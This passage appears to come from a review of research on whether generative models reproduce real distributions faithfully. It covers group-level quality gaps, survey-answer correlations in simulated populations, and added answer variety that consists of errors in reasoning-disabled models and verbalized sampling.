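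The problem also occurs in real models. When Vérine and colleagues discarded surplus outputs from face generators and small language models to correct the shares of men and women, the two groups still differed in quality and variety. They propose that a model should be about equally close to the real distribution for every group, and they fine-tune it to reduce the divergence of whichever group is currently worst. In their tests, this did at least as well on their criterion as earlier methods, though the model's overall quality then depends on the group that is hardest to model.

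A model can get every share right and still produce combinations that should not exist, or omit real ones like the women over 60 in the earlier example. If half of a population supports one policy and the other half supports a rival policy, a model that answers each question separately could match both shares while a quarter of its simulated people favour both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for such failures using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Models fine-tuned on text by members of each group came closer to the real answers on single questions than a model that was only instructed to play a member. The instructed model was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither came close to the human pattern. Williams and colleagues calculated the correlations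 from group averages, so the test shows whether groups differ in the right ways but not whether any simulated individual holds a believable set of views.

Added variety may consist only of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the OLMo 3 Think models from reasoning, the models' answers to school maths problems contradicted one another more often, and a measure of logical variety rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Accuracy fell by 18%, and the researchers attribute the extra variety to a wider range of wrong answers. Verbalized sampling carries a similar risk when the prompt asks for improbable answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on questions with known answers, lowering the probability limit generally spread the answers more evenly, but lowering it below 0.9 also made more of them wrong. With limits under 0.01, the models often returned nothing.
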